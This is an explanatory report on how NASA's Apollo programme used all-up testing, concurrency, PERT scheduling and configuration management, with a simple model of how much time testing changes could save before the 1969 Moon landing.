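# All-up testing and systems management in Apollo: how far management set the date of the Moon landing, and whether it can shift AI timelines

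## What did NASA have to build, and how late was it in 1963?

Project Apollo was the American programme that first landed people on the Moon. In a speech to Congress on 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man there and returning him safely to Earth "before this decade is out". The first landing came on 20 July 1969, 98 months after the speech and five months before the deadline.

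In autumn 1963 George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, ordered all-up testing, which means flying a complete vehicle, with all stages live and a real spacecraft, from the first test flight. He also rebuilt the Apollo programme around systems management, the central control of a large project's design, schedule, cost and testing. *Exploring the Unknown*, NASA's collection of documents from the programme, says many people regard the all-up decision as key to meeting the Moon landing deadline. Whether they are right depends on what was delaying the programme. Artificial intelligence now raises the same question of how far better organisation can bring forward a date that seems to depend on money and hardware.

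### The rocket, the spacecraft and the three centres

The Saturn V was a stack of three rockets, called stages, that fired in turn. The first stage, the S-IC, lifted the vehicle off the pad with F-1 engines. The second, the S-II, took over with J-2 engines, which burned liquid hydrogen. The third, the S-IVB, finished the climb into Earth orbit and then fired again to send the spacecraft towards the Moon. An instrument unit, a ring of guidance equipment above the third stage, steered the vehicle.

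NASA was also developing two smaller rockets. The Saturn I had roughly a fifth of the Saturn V's thrust and could reach only Earth orbit. The Saturn IB was an improved version with the S-IVB as its upper stage, so each of its flights also tested part of the Saturn V.

The spacecraft had three parts. Three astronauts travelled in the command module, a cone that was the only part to return to Earth. The service module was attached behind it and held the main engine. The lunar module carried two of them down to the surface and back up to the command module, which stayed in orbit around the Moon. This plan, called lunar orbit rendezvous, saved a lot of weight because the heavy parts never had to land. NASA took until 7 November 1962 to settle on it for good, more than 17 months after Kennedy's speech.

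Because of the delay, North American Aviation had started work on a command module that couldn't dock with another craft. American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*, a chapter of the official history *Chariots for Apollo*, explains that the company ended up developing two versions at once. Block I could fly only in Earth orbit, and Block II could dock with the lunar module.

Three NASA centres divided the work. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, was responsible for the rockets. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, under Robert Gilruth, was responsible for the spacecraft and the astronauts. Kurt Debus ran the launch centre at Cape Canaveral in Florida. Companies did most of the building. Boeing built the first stage, North American built the second stage and the command and service modules, and Grumman built the lunar module.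 At the end of 1965 NASA employed 34,300 people and its contractors another 376,700.

### What holds a project up

Suppose a dinner includes meat that needs three hours in the oven and half an hour to rest, a pie that needs two hours, and potatoes that need one. Dinner cannot start until three and a half hours after the meat goes in, even if more people help with the potatoes. Roasting and resting the meat form the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's earliest finishing date. If the butcher delivers the meat late, it is also the pacing item, the late component that holds up everything else.

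If a better oven cuts the roasting from three hours to one, dinner is ready an hour and a half earlier, not two, because the pie now takes longest. Shortening the critical path makes the finish earlier by the same amount only until another chain of tasks becomes the longest, and shortening any other chain doesn't change the finish at all.

Within weeks of Kennedy's speech, a NASA team under William Fleming listed 1,200 tasks for the Moon landing and estimated the time, labour and cost of each. In NASA's *Project Apollo*, Robert Seamans, then the agency's general manager, recalls that the "long poles in the tent", the tasks that determined the schedule, were buying land and putting up buildings, which came ahead of the rockets.

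By 1963 the problems had shifted to the hardware. The F-1 engine suffered from combustion instability (uneven burning, which can wreck an engine), and Huntsville had ignored an offer of help from NASA's own propulsion laboratory. The spacecraft was also late. When Mueller sent two deputies to North American's plant that year, the head of the division admitted that the first command module meant for orbital flight had slipped by ten months. He also complained that NASA had made decisions late and kept ordering changes, a fair complaint given how long NASA had taken to choose a route to the Moon. Testing rockets faster would not make the spacecraft ready sooner, so the effect of all-up testing on the landing date depends on whether the rocket or the spacecraft was holding up the schedule.

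### From 1967 to 1971

Before Kennedy's speech, nobody at NASA was promising a landing in the 1960s. A schedule from January 1961, which the blog tgangale1 (2019) describes, put a crewed flight past the Moon in late 1969, a crewed orbit in early 1970 and a landing at an unspecified date later in the 1970s. Kennedy's speechwriters drafted a promise to land in 1967, and NASA's administrator, James Webb, telephoned the White House to get the wording loosened. NASA still kept 1967 as its working target, and Fleming's team judged it feasible if funding came immediately and there were no catastrophes or labour slowdowns.

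In a letter to Kennedy on 29 October 1962, NASA (1962) still gave late 1967 as the target for the first landing. Webb, who signed the letter, put the chance of meeting any target set so far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty", but called the odds of a landing within the decade excellent. The aim was to pick a date that was difficult but not impossible and schedule the work against it, so that everyone would work hard. A delay past late 1967 was therefore partly a delay against a date that Webb did not treat as a forecast.

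Brainerd Holmes, who had run human spaceflight since October 1961, thought money was the obstacle and wanted another $400 million for the 1963 financial year. Webb refused to ask Congress for it. He also refused to take it from NASA's other programmes, because he feared that an all-out race for the Moon would wreck the agency's work in science and technology. The quarrel got into *Time* magazine, apparently through Holmes, and on 21 November 1962 Kennedy called both men to the White House. On a tape of the meeting, quoted in the essay on Apollo in NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, Kennedy told Webb that the landing was the agency's top priority, and that he would not otherwise spend such sums, since "I'm not that interested in space".

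Holmes did not get his money, though. Kennedy asked at the meeting whether the extra funds would bring the landing forward. Seamans (2023), who sided with Webb, recalled in his memoir, *Aiming at Targets*, telling him that NASA would really need them just to keep the landing in 1967. Three weeks earlier, Webb had written that a similar sum would bring the landing forward by six months. If Seamans remembered correctly, the target had begun to slip before anyone formally changed it.

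In January 1963 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, made a narrower case for about $100 million quickly for the Saturn V. He argued that time lost on the rocket could not be made up later, whereas a rocket finished early could wait for its spacecraft. By March the administration had still not asked Congress for a supplement, and Holmes testified that the refusal had already delayed Apollo and Gemini by four or five months. Gemini, the two-man programme in which NASA meant to practise bringing spacecraft together in orbit, was running at almost double its original cost. Kennedy backed Webb again. Holmes resigned on 12 June, and Mueller, who came from a company that had helped the Air Force manage its missile programmes, took over on 1 September.

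### The Disher and Tischler assessment

One of Mueller's first acts was to ask two experienced NASA engineers, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, for a private opinion on the schedule. They reported two weeks later, on 28 September 1963. According to the excerpts NASA published from their briefing charts, they expected the first landing attempt to come in "about late 1971" and thought a landing within the decade was unlikely "with acceptable risk". They estimated that getting to the first attempt would cost about $24 billion.

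Disher and Tischler were aiming for a date with about a 50% chance of being right, and Webb had given late 1967 a 50% chance at best. So at roughly the same confidence, the expected landing had slipped four years in eleven months.

Some of those four years came from limited funding rather than engineering trouble. Webb's plan had assumed a NASA budget of $6.2 billion for the 1964 financial year, far more than the agency was going to get. Disher and Tischler worked from official funding guidelines and a ceiling of $3 billion a year for research and development from 1966 onwards. They thought more money could shorten the delay by one to two years.

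Two of Disher and Tischler's other ground rules also had a large effect. The rules allowed two scheduled flights for each mission the programme had to accomplish and at most four crewed flights a year, so each crewed mission took up half a year of flying. A plan with fewer missions would therefore have produced an earlier date, even with the same engines and budget. Disher and Tischler did not reduce the number of missions because their terms ruled out any basic change of approach, but Mueller made such a change a month later.

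Accounts of the briefing often also give a one-in-ten chance of landing by 1970. That figure comes from the *Chariots for Apollo* chapter that American Spacecraft reproduces, and *Getting to the moon on time* (2019), the University of North Dakota's profile of Disher, takes it from the same book. The published charts are consistent with the figure but don't contain it, so the date of late 1971 is better supported than the odds.

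Mueller took the two men to brief Seamans, who found the presentation unsatisfactory. According to a 1976 note by NASA's historian on the agency's copy, Seamans asked for all copies to be withdrawn. In some accounts, he asked for them to be destroyed. He had reason to worry, because the official schedule was years more optimistic and Congress was deciding on the budget. At the end of November, two months after the briefing, Bureau of the Budget staff were still working from an official date of late 1968, though they added that everyone recognised some slippage was inevitable.

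In 1964 Disher gave an earlier date, telling the NBC correspondent Peter Hackes that the landing would come around the middle of 1969, on the Sea of Tranquility. He was right about both the date and the site. The interview is weak evidence of what he privately believed, because a NASA official was unlikely to say 1971 on television. But it is consistent with reading the 1971 date as an estimate for one particular plan, which Mueller had by then replaced.

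### The money Mueller could expect

Mueller could not count on extra money to make up the delay. Kennedy had requested about $5.7 billion for NASA for the 1964 financial year, half a billion less than Webb's plan assumed, and Congress granted $5.1 billion. That was $1.3 billion more than the year before, so the programme was growing fast, but not as fast as its schedule required.

The political case for hurrying was weakening as well. On 20 September 1963, eight days before Disher and Tischler gave their briefing, Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that Americans and Soviets might go to the Moon together. In October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told visiting journalists that his country had no plans to send anyone. Prominent scientists were complaining about the cost. In a draft of 29 November, the Budget Bureau's staff asked whether the government should consider "backing off"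 from the landing altogether, and estimated that dropping both Apollo and the Saturn V would save nearly $2.5 billion in 1965. They made no recommendation, and the question was by then close to moot because Kennedy had died a week earlier and the landing was becoming his memorial.

### Dividing the 98 months

Two dates divide the time between the speech and the landing into three parts. Mueller sent the three centres his new flight plan in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963) on 31 October 1963, and the first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967.

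| Period | From | To | Whole months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Mueller's order | 25 May 1961 | 31 October 1963 | 29 |
| From the order to the first Saturn V flight | 31 October 1963 | 9 November 1967 | 48 |
| From the first flight to the landing | 9 November 1967 | 20 July 1969 | 20 |

(The whole months come to 97. The leftover days make up almost all of the other one.)

Mueller had no influence on the first 29 months. NASA spent them choosing a route, finding sites, hiring people and signing contracts, so only earlier or better decisions by other people could have shortened them. The next 48 months are the longest stretch and the hardest to explain. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another of NASA's histories, says that by the end of 1963 the agency had settled the spacecraft design and the basic mission plan, but still had years of testing and all of Gemini ahead. Money,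 technical luck and management could each have changed how long that took. In the last 20 months the Saturn V was flying, and the number of test flights NASA needed before attempting a landing affected the landing date most directly. The remaining question is how much time anyone could have cut from each of the three periods, and how much Mueller's two changes did cut.

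## Why should flying everything at once save time?

When Mueller took over, NASA planned to test the Saturn V in steps, adding one live stage per flight and using dummies for the rest. According to *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980), the plan Holmes had left called for only the first stage to fire on the first flight, in March 1966, and for the first two to fire on the second, in July 1966. By NASA's usual practice, a third flight would then have added the third stage and a fourth the spacecraft. Mueller ordered all four steps combined into one flight, which he scheduled for January 1967.

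Mueller's first Saturn V would therefore fly ten months later than Holmes's. If Holmes's four-month spacing had continued, the first complete vehicle would have flown in March 1967, so on paper Mueller gained only two months. The two schedules are hard to compare, though, because Mueller wanted dates that NASA had a good chance of meeting, and Disher and Tischler had just found the old schedule years too optimistic.

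### The trouble with dummy stages

Mueller explained his reasoning mostly in interviews decades later, when he knew the method had worked. In *Interview Transcript George E. Mueller* (Bergen, 1998), he starts from the premise that NASA could not land anyone within the decade with the existing test programme. That is a reason to want a faster method, but it doesn't show that all-up testing would be faster.

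Mueller's engineering argument was that testing stages separately wasted work. Preparing a single stage to fly by itself takes a lot of effort, and engineers still have to do the work needed for the full rocket. He told Klesius (2011) in *A&S Interview* that stage-by-stage testing meant designing a new vehicle every time NASA added a stage. Two days before his order, at a meeting of his management council, he had called this "dead-end" testing, meaning tests of equipment that would need major changes before it could do its real job.

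In *Saturn the Giant*, von Braun gives the example of a dummy upper stage, which needs ballast. The obvious choice is water, but liquid hydrogen takes up far more room than the same weight of water, so a rocket with water ballast would be much shorter than the real Saturn V. Air would flow round it differently and it would bend differently, so a good flight would not show that the full-length rocket was stable. Engineers could get the length right by building bigger tanks and filling them with liquid hydrogen, but then, Mueller's side argued, they might as well burn it. Even a short rocket, however, would have shown whether five F-1 engines could work together in flight, which was the purpose of the first step.

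Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, told Bilstein that stepwise testing would also have meant reconfiguring the launch site for every launch. The arms and propellant lines on the launch tower have to meet the rocket at the right height, so a shorter rocket needs a different arrangement.

Mueller also thought stepwise testing started with the wrong stage. He expected the second stage to fail more often than the first, because engineers spend more time on the first. Debus, who ran the launch centre, supported him early on, having seen rockets blow up with no particular pattern in which stage failed. If any stage can fail, a flight with only one live stage leaves most of the possible failures for later flights. Mueller told Klesius that one all-up launch had at least a chance of producing data that would otherwise take three to five launches.

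### A model of the timing

How much time all-up testing saves depends on when the parts are ready. Mueller assumed that the stages, already in production, would all be ready at about the same time. A simple model made for this report shows how much the time saved depends on that assumption.

Let r1, r2 and r3 be the dates when the three stages are ready, and r4 the date when the spacecraft is ready. Let c be one flight cycle, the time from one test flight to the next, including analysis, repairs and preparation of the pad. Suppose for now that no flight fails.

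In stepwise testing, work on the first flight starts at r1 and the results are in by r1 + c. The second flight needs both those results and the second stage, so it starts at r1 + c or r2, whichever is later, and takes another cycle. Carrying this through to the fourth flight gives:

Stepwise testing ends at max(r1 + 4c, r2 + 3c, r3 + 2c, r4 + c)

Here "max" means the latest of the dates in brackets. All-up testing has to wait for the last part and then takes one cycle:

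All-up testing ends at max(r1, r2, r3, r4) + c

The saving is the difference between the two dates. In the table below, "late" means later than every other part, and the last column uses Holmes's four-month spacing.

| Situation | Stepwise ends | All-up ends | Saving | Saving if c is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts ready together, at r | r + 4c | r + c | 3c | 12 months |
| Second stage late by at least one cycle | r2 + 3c | r2 + c | 2c | 8 months |
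| Third stage late by at least two cycles | r3 + 2c | r3 + c | c | 4 months |
| Spacecraft late by at least three cycles | r4 + c | r4 + c | 0 | 0 months |

The 12 months in the first row match the extra time that Bilstein gives for a programme of four separate flights. More frequent launches would reduce the saving. Mueller scheduled the first four Saturn V flights three months apart and the later ones two months apart. The largest possible saving is nine months at the first spacing and six months at the second.

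If the second stage is late, stepwise testing still has three flights left when it arrives and all-up testing has only one, so all-up testing still saves two cycles. If the spacecraft is late, NASA can fly the stages one by one while it waits. Both methods then have one flight left when the spacecraft arrives, so all-up testing saves no time. When NASA launched its Ares I-X rocket with a dummy upper stage in 2009, Mueller told Klesius that he would have argued for an all-up flight, but he also said that NASA had not yet developed the other stages. An all-up flight would have had to wait for them.

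All-up testing brings a crewed flight forward, as in the first row, only if the people in charge accept a shorter flight record. By the end of a stepwise series, the first stage has flown four times, the second three times and the third twice. After one all-up flight, each has flown once. If NASA had insisted on four flights of the first stage before putting anyone on board, it would have needed four all-up flights too. The saving of 3c would then have disappeared, although every part would have flown four times.

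Von Braun recalls that, before Mueller, a crew would have had to wait for at least ten uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, which was already far fewer than for the rockets that carried the first astronauts. Mueller was willing to fly a crew after two successful uncrewed flights. That decision was separate from the decision to fly the complete rocket on the first flight, and it may well have mattered more for the date of the landing.

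The model also assumes the same flight cycle for both methods, which isn't quite accurate for either. Stepwise testing needs new dummies and a rebuilt pad each time, while all-up testing makes the first launch harder to prepare. *Apollo 4*, a NASA history of the first Saturn V launch, lists 456 prelaunch tests and attributes part of the delay before that launch to the all-up procedure.

### What a failure costs

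Rockets of this period failed often. In his foreword to Bilstein, William Lucas, a later director of the Huntsville centre, writes that officials expected half of the ten Saturn I rockets to fail. (None did.)

A fault that engineers can diagnose adds about one cycle under either method, since they have to fix it and fly again, so the gap between the two end dates stays the same. All-up testing does better if the rocket gets far enough to reveal faults in several parts, because engineers can fix them all before the next flight. It does worse if the first stage explodes after a minute, because engineers learn nothing about the stages above it.

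Stepwise testing also gives parts more chances to fail. Suppose each live part has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight. One all-up flight has four live parts, counting the spacecraft, and a 66% chance of success (0.9 to the fourth power). The four stepwise flights have one, two, three and four live parts, which makes ten chances to fail, so the probability that every flight succeeds is 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). If failures come instead from design faults that appear on a part's first flight and that engineers then fix permanently, both methods face the same four risks.

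Stepwise testing finishes first in one case, when a long wait for one part leaves time to find faults in the others. Suppose the stages are ready in month 0 and the spacecraft in month 16, each test cycle takes four months, and the first stage has a hidden fault. In stepwise testing, the first stage fails in month 4 and succeeds in month 8. The second stage succeeds in month 12, the third in month 16, and the spacecraft flight ends in month 20. All-up testing can't begin until month 16, so it reveals the fault in month 20 and ends in month 24.

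NASA could get round this by flying live stages with a dummy spacecraft. In his reply to Mueller on 8 November 1963, von Braun agreed to all-up testing on the first flight but wanted a "fall back" position in case of engineering, scheduling or funding problems. He told Mueller that his team was solidly behind the idea, which Bilstein says was a slight exaggeration.

Many of that team opposed it, for reasons that were hard to dismiss. They had fired dozens of V-2s before that missile was ready for use, and had seen repeated failures of its successors, the Redstone and the Jupiter. They worried most about the second stage, whose five engines burned liquid hydrogen, a fuel some of them still did not trust. Walter Haeussermann, one of von Braun's senior engineers, pointed out that nobody knew how to estimate the probability that a new stage would work on its first flight.

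Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V at Huntsville, thought Mueller's experience with missiles was a poor guide to testing the Saturn V. The Air Force was using all-up testing on the Minuteman, a much smaller missile with solid fuel. In December 1963 Rudolph showed Seamans models of the Minuteman and the Saturn V, built to the same scale, explained how much simpler the missile was, and said, "Now really, Bob!" Seamans saw the point. Mueller answered "So what?" when Rudolph later made the same comparison for him.

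Mueller would have answered better by citing the Saturn I, a liquid-fuelled rocket that Huntsville had by then launched four times without a failure. *Apollo 4* lists those successes among the reasons for his decision. But all four flights carried dummy upper stages, so Rudolph could also have cited them in favour of testing stage by stage.

The stepwise side was clearly right that an all-up failure would be worse than a stepwise one. The first Saturn V cost about $135 million and its spacecraft another $45 million, according to Bilstein, and an all-up failure could destroy both. Missouri S&T's *George Mueller* quotes Mueller on what he risked: "The whole Apollo program and my reputation would have gone down the drain." A failure in Holmes's first flight would have destroyed one live stage and some ballast. It would also have been easier to explain, because only one major thing was new, whereas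 after an all-up failure engineers might have several new stages to suspect and very little wreckage.

### Testing on the ground and measuring in flight

All-up testing makes sense only if most faults are fixed before the first flight. Aircraft makers can fly a prototype for hundreds of hours, but every part of a Saturn V flew only once, so engineers had to test the parts on the ground instead. NASA's description of its spacecraft tests includes both aims, testing as many things as possible on each flight and doing as much development as possible on the ground.

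The F-1 engine shows how far this went. *Remembering the Giants* (Fisher and Rahman, 2009) includes an account by Robert Biggs, a lead engineer on the F-1 at Rocketdyne, which built the engine. The F-1 had to run for 165 seconds on a normal flight, and the last column compares its firing times with that figure.

| F-1 running time | Seconds | Equivalent flights |
|---|---|---|
| Ground firing of each flight engine | 330 | 2 |
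| Requirement for approving the design (with 20 starts) | 2,250 | about 14 |
| Each of the six most heavily tested engines | over 5,000 | over 30 |
| All engines, whole programme | over 280,000 | about 1,700 |

The 330 seconds consist of a 40-second firing, a full-length firing and 125 seconds with all five engines mounted in the stage. Bilstein gives a higher average of 650 seconds per engine. The 65 engines that flew ran for a combined total of less than 11,000 seconds in flight, so at least 96% of all F-1 running time was on the ground, some of it after the first launch.

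Rocketdyne also declared in advance which firings would count towards the engine's reliability, so that nobody could leave out the bad ones afterwards. The engine got through the equivalent of 336 tests without a failure. By the usual statistical rule, that puts the failure rate below about 0.9% per firing with 95% confidence. For a stage with five engines, the chance of losing one would be at most about 4%, provided the test stand resembles flight closely enough.

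The engine was nowhere near that good at the start. From June 1962, combustion instability damaged F-1 engines on eleven occasions and destroyed three of them. McCutcheon (2021) reports in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* that Rocketdyne ran about 2,000 tests over two years to fix the problem, trying 14 patterns for the injector, the plate that sprays propellants into the combustion chamber, and 15 arrangements of metal baffles on its face. To check a design's stability, engineers set off a small bomb inside the running engine, and the disturbance had to die out within 45 thousandths of a second. With a four-month flight cycle, NASA could have made six flights in those two years.

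Ground tests also preserved evidence that a flight would have scattered over the Atlantic. Four engines were lost when their liquid oxygen pumps failed, and fires destroyed the failed parts. Engineers didn't find the cause until 18 November 1963, when a pump failed without catching fire and they found a broken vane inside it. That was 18 days after Mueller ordered the first Saturn V to fly complete. Firing a whole stage on the ground also caught an assembly mistake. On the eleventh production first stage, a mechanic had fitted a line over a cover that should have been removed, and the resulting fuel leak started a fire on the stand. Biggs thought that only a test of the complete stage would have found the mistake.

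The first Saturn V flight also tested fewer new stages than the phrase "all-up" suggests. Only the first and second stages had never flown, since the third had already flown on the Saturn IB.

Engineers depend on telemetry, the measurements a rocket radios down in flight, to find faults that ground tests miss. *Apollo 4* gives 4,098 planned measurements for the first Saturn V flight, about two thirds of them on the rocket and the rest on the spacecraft. The data came down at about 300 printed pages a second, compared with one page a second in Mercury, the programme that flew the first American astronauts. On the second flight, temperature readings led engineers to a broken fuel line that ground tests had missed because nobody had run them in a vacuum.

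Finally, NASA needed spare rockets, and money to build them before it knew whether the first would work. Mueller's schedule listed 15 Saturn Vs. Officially, the seventh would be the first to carry a crew, and the third to sixth would make uncrewed "man-rating" flights to show that the vehicle was safe enough for people. Those four rockets could carry astronauts instead if the first two succeeded, and if one of the first two failed, NASA could try again with another. The third rocket was due at the Cape in January 1967, the month of the first planned flight, so if that flight had revealed a serious design fault, NASA would have had to repair at least two more rockets it had already built.

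## How did the program offices and configuration management work?

NASA built later Saturn Vs before the first had flown. This was an example of concurrency, which means developing, testing and producing parts of a system at the same time instead of in sequence. Concurrency saves months of waiting, but a design change can then affect hardware that several factories have already built. Someone therefore has to know exactly what is in each rocket and decide who must alter what. NASA gave that job to its program offices, which used configuration management to do it. Much of the method came from the Air Force.

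### Concurrency in the Air Force

Between the world wars, the Army bought aircraft by a method called "fly before you buy". A company built a prototype, the Army tested it, the company changed the design, and production began only after the tests. According to Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo*, a history of systems management, this could not work for missiles because each test flight uses up a missile, so a test programme needs a production line from the start.

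In 1954 the Air Force put Bernard Schriever in charge of its intercontinental missiles, with an office in a vacant church building near Los Angeles airport. Schriever overlapped the design, testing and manufacture of the missiles with preparations for using them. Others had worked this way during the war, but he coined the word "concurrency" to explain it to outsiders, including the people paying for it. He also guarded against failures by using two competing suppliers for some components and a second missile, the Titan, as a backup for the first, the Atlas.

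Convair, the company developing the Atlas, expected to be the one that made all the parts fit together. Schriever instead hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, as systems engineer. It analysed the missile as a whole and directed the other companies' technical work, and the Air Force barred it from making any of the hardware itself. Working with nuclear scientists, Ramo-Wooldridge found that a blunter nose cone could weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. The whole missile could then weigh 240,000 pounds instead of 460,000 and needed three engines instead of five. A company responsible only for the engines would have had no reason to look for that saving. (Mueller's former employer, Space Technology Laboratories, grew out of Ramo-Wooldridge.)

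Schriever also cut paperwork. In 1955 a missile test facility needed 38 approvals or concurrences from the Air Force and the Defense Department. He and his allies got the department to route all missile decisions through a single committee, which reviewed one development plan a year. By 1958 the lead time for industrial facilities had fallen from 251 days to 43.

His office was much less successful at keeping records. Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding instructions to the other companies, but its staff often preferred to persuade people in meetings. As a result, many design changes were not recorded in any legal or contractual document. When the Air Force tried to settle the contracts, the companies' work did not match the official record, and the cost overruns exceeded any existing or planned budget. In June 1956 a committee concluded that almost everyone "had been more interested in getting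 his work done fast than in observing regulations". Agreeing on new procedures took more than six months. Meanwhile the Atlas began its test flights and failed alarmingly often.

Johnson traces systems management to efforts to fix this. Engineers tested more and controlled changes more tightly, and managers insisted on seeing the cost and delay of each change as well as the technical case for it. By 1962 an Air Force officer, Benjamin Bellis, was arguing that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS". Samuel Phillips, the general who had run the Minuteman program, brought this approach to NASA in 1964, when he joined Mueller and became director of the Apollo program office in Washington.

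### The five-part program office

In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), a discussion among Apollo veterans, Owen Morris, chief engineer of the lunar module, explains why NASA needed such a system. On earlier projects he had known almost everyone involved and could manage through personal relations. Apollo had tens of thousands of people, and he thought getting them to understand how the programme worked was probably the biggest challenge.

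Mueller thought the three centres were too independent and told headquarters too little. Under a reorganisation that took effect in November 1963, their directors reported to him instead of to Seamans. Bilstein (1974), in *The Saturn Management Concept*, dates Huntsville's own reorganisation to 1 September, the day Mueller took over, which suggests the centre had planned at least part of it under Holmes. Huntsville's reorganisation separated its laboratories from a new division that managed the contractors. The new division had three program offices, for the Saturn I and IB, the Saturn V and the engines. A program office is a staff with authority over one project across several centres and contractors.

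Mueller's own contribution was to give every Apollo program office the same five divisions.

| Division | Main work |
|---|---|
| Program control | Budgets, schedules, contracts, logistics and configuration management |
| Systems engineering | Descriptions of the mission and specifications for the complete system |
| Testing | Test plans, standards and checkout requirements |
| Reliability and quality | Quality standards, statistics and failure reports |
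| Flight operations | Making sure that the hardware was ready for crewed flight |

NASA staff called these divisions the "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials. Each box in Huntsville had a counterpart in Washington, and staff in the two offices spoke every day. This created a form of dual reporting. Rudolph, who ran the Saturn V office, formally took orders from Mueller through von Braun, but his testing manager also dealt directly with the testing staff at headquarters. News of a failed test could therefore reach Washington without a stage manager, Rudolph and von Braun each having to pass it on. Bilstein quotes a long-time observer who thought this kept misunderstandings to a minimum, because "like persons were talking at both ends".

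The structure also created rivals inside each office. Alongside the five boxes, Rudolph had a manager for each stage, and stage managers tended to put their own stage first. He gave the heads of the boxes equal authority so that someone would follow work such as testing through the whole rocket. Bilstein writes that the two groups in Rudolph's office "jousted". Other program offices gave the hardware managers more power.

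Mueller's management council sat above the program offices and brought the centre directors together each month. Rees described the usual agenda as money, progress against the schedule, technical problems and motivation. Rudolph also held his own long monthly reviews. Mueller convened the chief executives of the main contractors as well, and they toured one another's plants and NASA's centres. He later said that Apollo could not have succeeded without this group. That is a strong claim for a series of visits, but the group did give him direct access to the people who could move staff and money inside the companies.

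### PERT and the control room

NASA used PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, to see which delays mattered. The technique came from the Navy's Polaris missile programme. Planners list every task, estimate how long it will take and note which other tasks must finish before it can start. They work forwards through this network of tasks to find the earliest time each one can finish, then backwards from the end to find the latest time it can finish without delaying the project. The gap between the two is the task's slack, and the tasks with no slack form the critical path. In the dinner described earlier, the meat has no slack, the pie has an hour and a half and the potatoes have two and a half hours. For an uncertain task, planners make an optimistic estimate a, a most likely estimate m and a pessimistic estimate b, and use the average (a + 4m + b)/6. For a test that will probably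 take four weeks, but could take two or twelve, they would use five weeks. These averages tend to make the final date too early when several chains of tasks meet, because the project has to wait for the slowest chain.

The Saturn V network covered about 90,000 events, which Huntsville condensed into 800 entries on a huge wall chart. Technicians on factory floors around the country monitored the work and recorded its progress on computer cards and tapes. If one exhaust pipe in California had a problem, managers could look up which stage test it would delay and whether that would delay a launch.

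In 1964 von Braun called PERT the best available source on the state of the hardware, though it had missed a parts problem on a test version of the first stage. But the network had tens of thousands of events for each stage, and Richard Smith, who later ran the Saturn V office, found it hard to analyse and usually out of date. People could also manipulate it to hide real problems, and it was extremely expensive. Huntsville phased it out at about the time of the first Saturn V flight, so NASA didn't use it there for most of the 20 months between that flight and the landing.

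The chart hung in Rudolph's control room, which Boeing developed for Huntsville under a contract awarded in 1965. Charts on sliding tracks surrounded a central table for fourteen people, and coded symbols showed whether each piece of work was early, late or on time. Every chart named the person responsible for its data so that someone in the meeting could telephone them. Notebooks listed who was responsible for each system at NASA and at the contractors, so if a valve failed, Rudolph's staff could call the engineers who knew about it instead of asking an office manager to find one.

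Headquarters, the other centres and the main contractors had similar rooms. Microphones in the ceiling of the Huntsville room let people elsewhere follow the discussion, and a leased telephone line carried copies of documents at about two pages a minute. Webb was delighted with the room and sent many generals, executives and foreign visitors to see it. The names on the charts are a reason to think the room saved time, since they shortened the search for someone who could fix a problem. The visitors' admiration is poor evidence of that.

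### Baselines and change boards

Configuration management means keeping an approved description of the hardware and allowing changes only by formal decision. Phillips issued the rules for Apollo in May 1964. He patterned them on Air Force procedures, according to *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch facilities, and Bilstein describes the system as a simplified version of the Air Force's. NASA's *Apollo configuration management manual* (NPC 500-1) ran to more than 300 pages.

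Configuration management controlled changes by starting from a baseline, an approved description of what was being built. NASA's *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970), a revision of the original, describes three baselines. The first set out what the programme required, the second what the design of each item had to achieve, and the third the product as built. At any later date, an item's official configuration was its baseline plus every change that NASA had approved and the factory had made since. Because Apollo developed its parts concurrently, each stage or module reached its baselines when it was ready, without waiting for all the others.

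Reviews and inspections established whether a baseline was sound:

- A preliminary design review checked the basic design before engineers worked out the details.
- A critical design review checked the detailed design before the factory committed itself to building it.
- A first article configuration inspection compared a finished item with its drawings, and also with the item that had gone through the qualification tests.

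The last of these showed that the item matched its paperwork and that engineers knew how it differed from the one they had tested, but not that it worked. Knowing the differences matters a great deal when every rocket flies only once. A ground test of one engine is evidence about the next only if the two are alike or engineers know every difference between them. Likewise, a repair designed for a fault found in flight on one Saturn V may not fit the next unless someone knows how the two rockets differ.

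Anyone who wanted to depart from a baseline had to submit a formal proposal to a configuration control board. There were six levels of control, and a proposal went only as high as its effects reached. Under the Huntsville rules that Bilstein describes, a change that affected only one stage could go to that stage's board, one that affected another stage went to the program office, and one that affected another centre's work went to a panel drawn from the centres. NASA treated the panel's agreement as a recommendation, which the program managers still had to approve. At the top, Phillips's board in Washington ruled on any change that would alter the launch date, the specification for the whole programme or the amount of hardware.

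Each board weighed the technical benefit against cost, weight, schedule and the effect on other parts. Under the 1970 manual, boards were to keep changes to a minimum and approve them only for safety or to meet official requirements, although the manual also encouraged changes that would save a lot of money without compromising either. The board then issued a written directive, and a contracting officer authorised the company to do the work. The centre recorded both the planned date of the change and the date the factory made it, a record that Schriever's office had lacked in 1956.

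### From a fire to a new hatch

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in a command module during a test on the launch pad. In his chapter of NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (1975), George Low, who took charge of the Apollo spacecraft in April 1967, lists poor control of changes as one of three mistakes behind the accident. The investigators couldn't establish exactly how the spacecraft was configured or what had been inside it. Phillips's manual had been in force for 32 months when the fire happened, so having rules was not enough to keep changes under control.

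Low expected the repairs to require many changes, so he set up a control board to handle them. Its members included Houston's chief engineer, the heads of flight operations and of the astronauts, a doctor, a scientist and senior managers from North American and Grumman. They met on Fridays at noon and often continued late into the night. They asked whether each change was necessary, how it would affect other parts, the computer programs and the astronauts' work, and how much time, money and weight it would require. Low made every decision himself, usually on the spot, and explained it in front of those who most disliked it.

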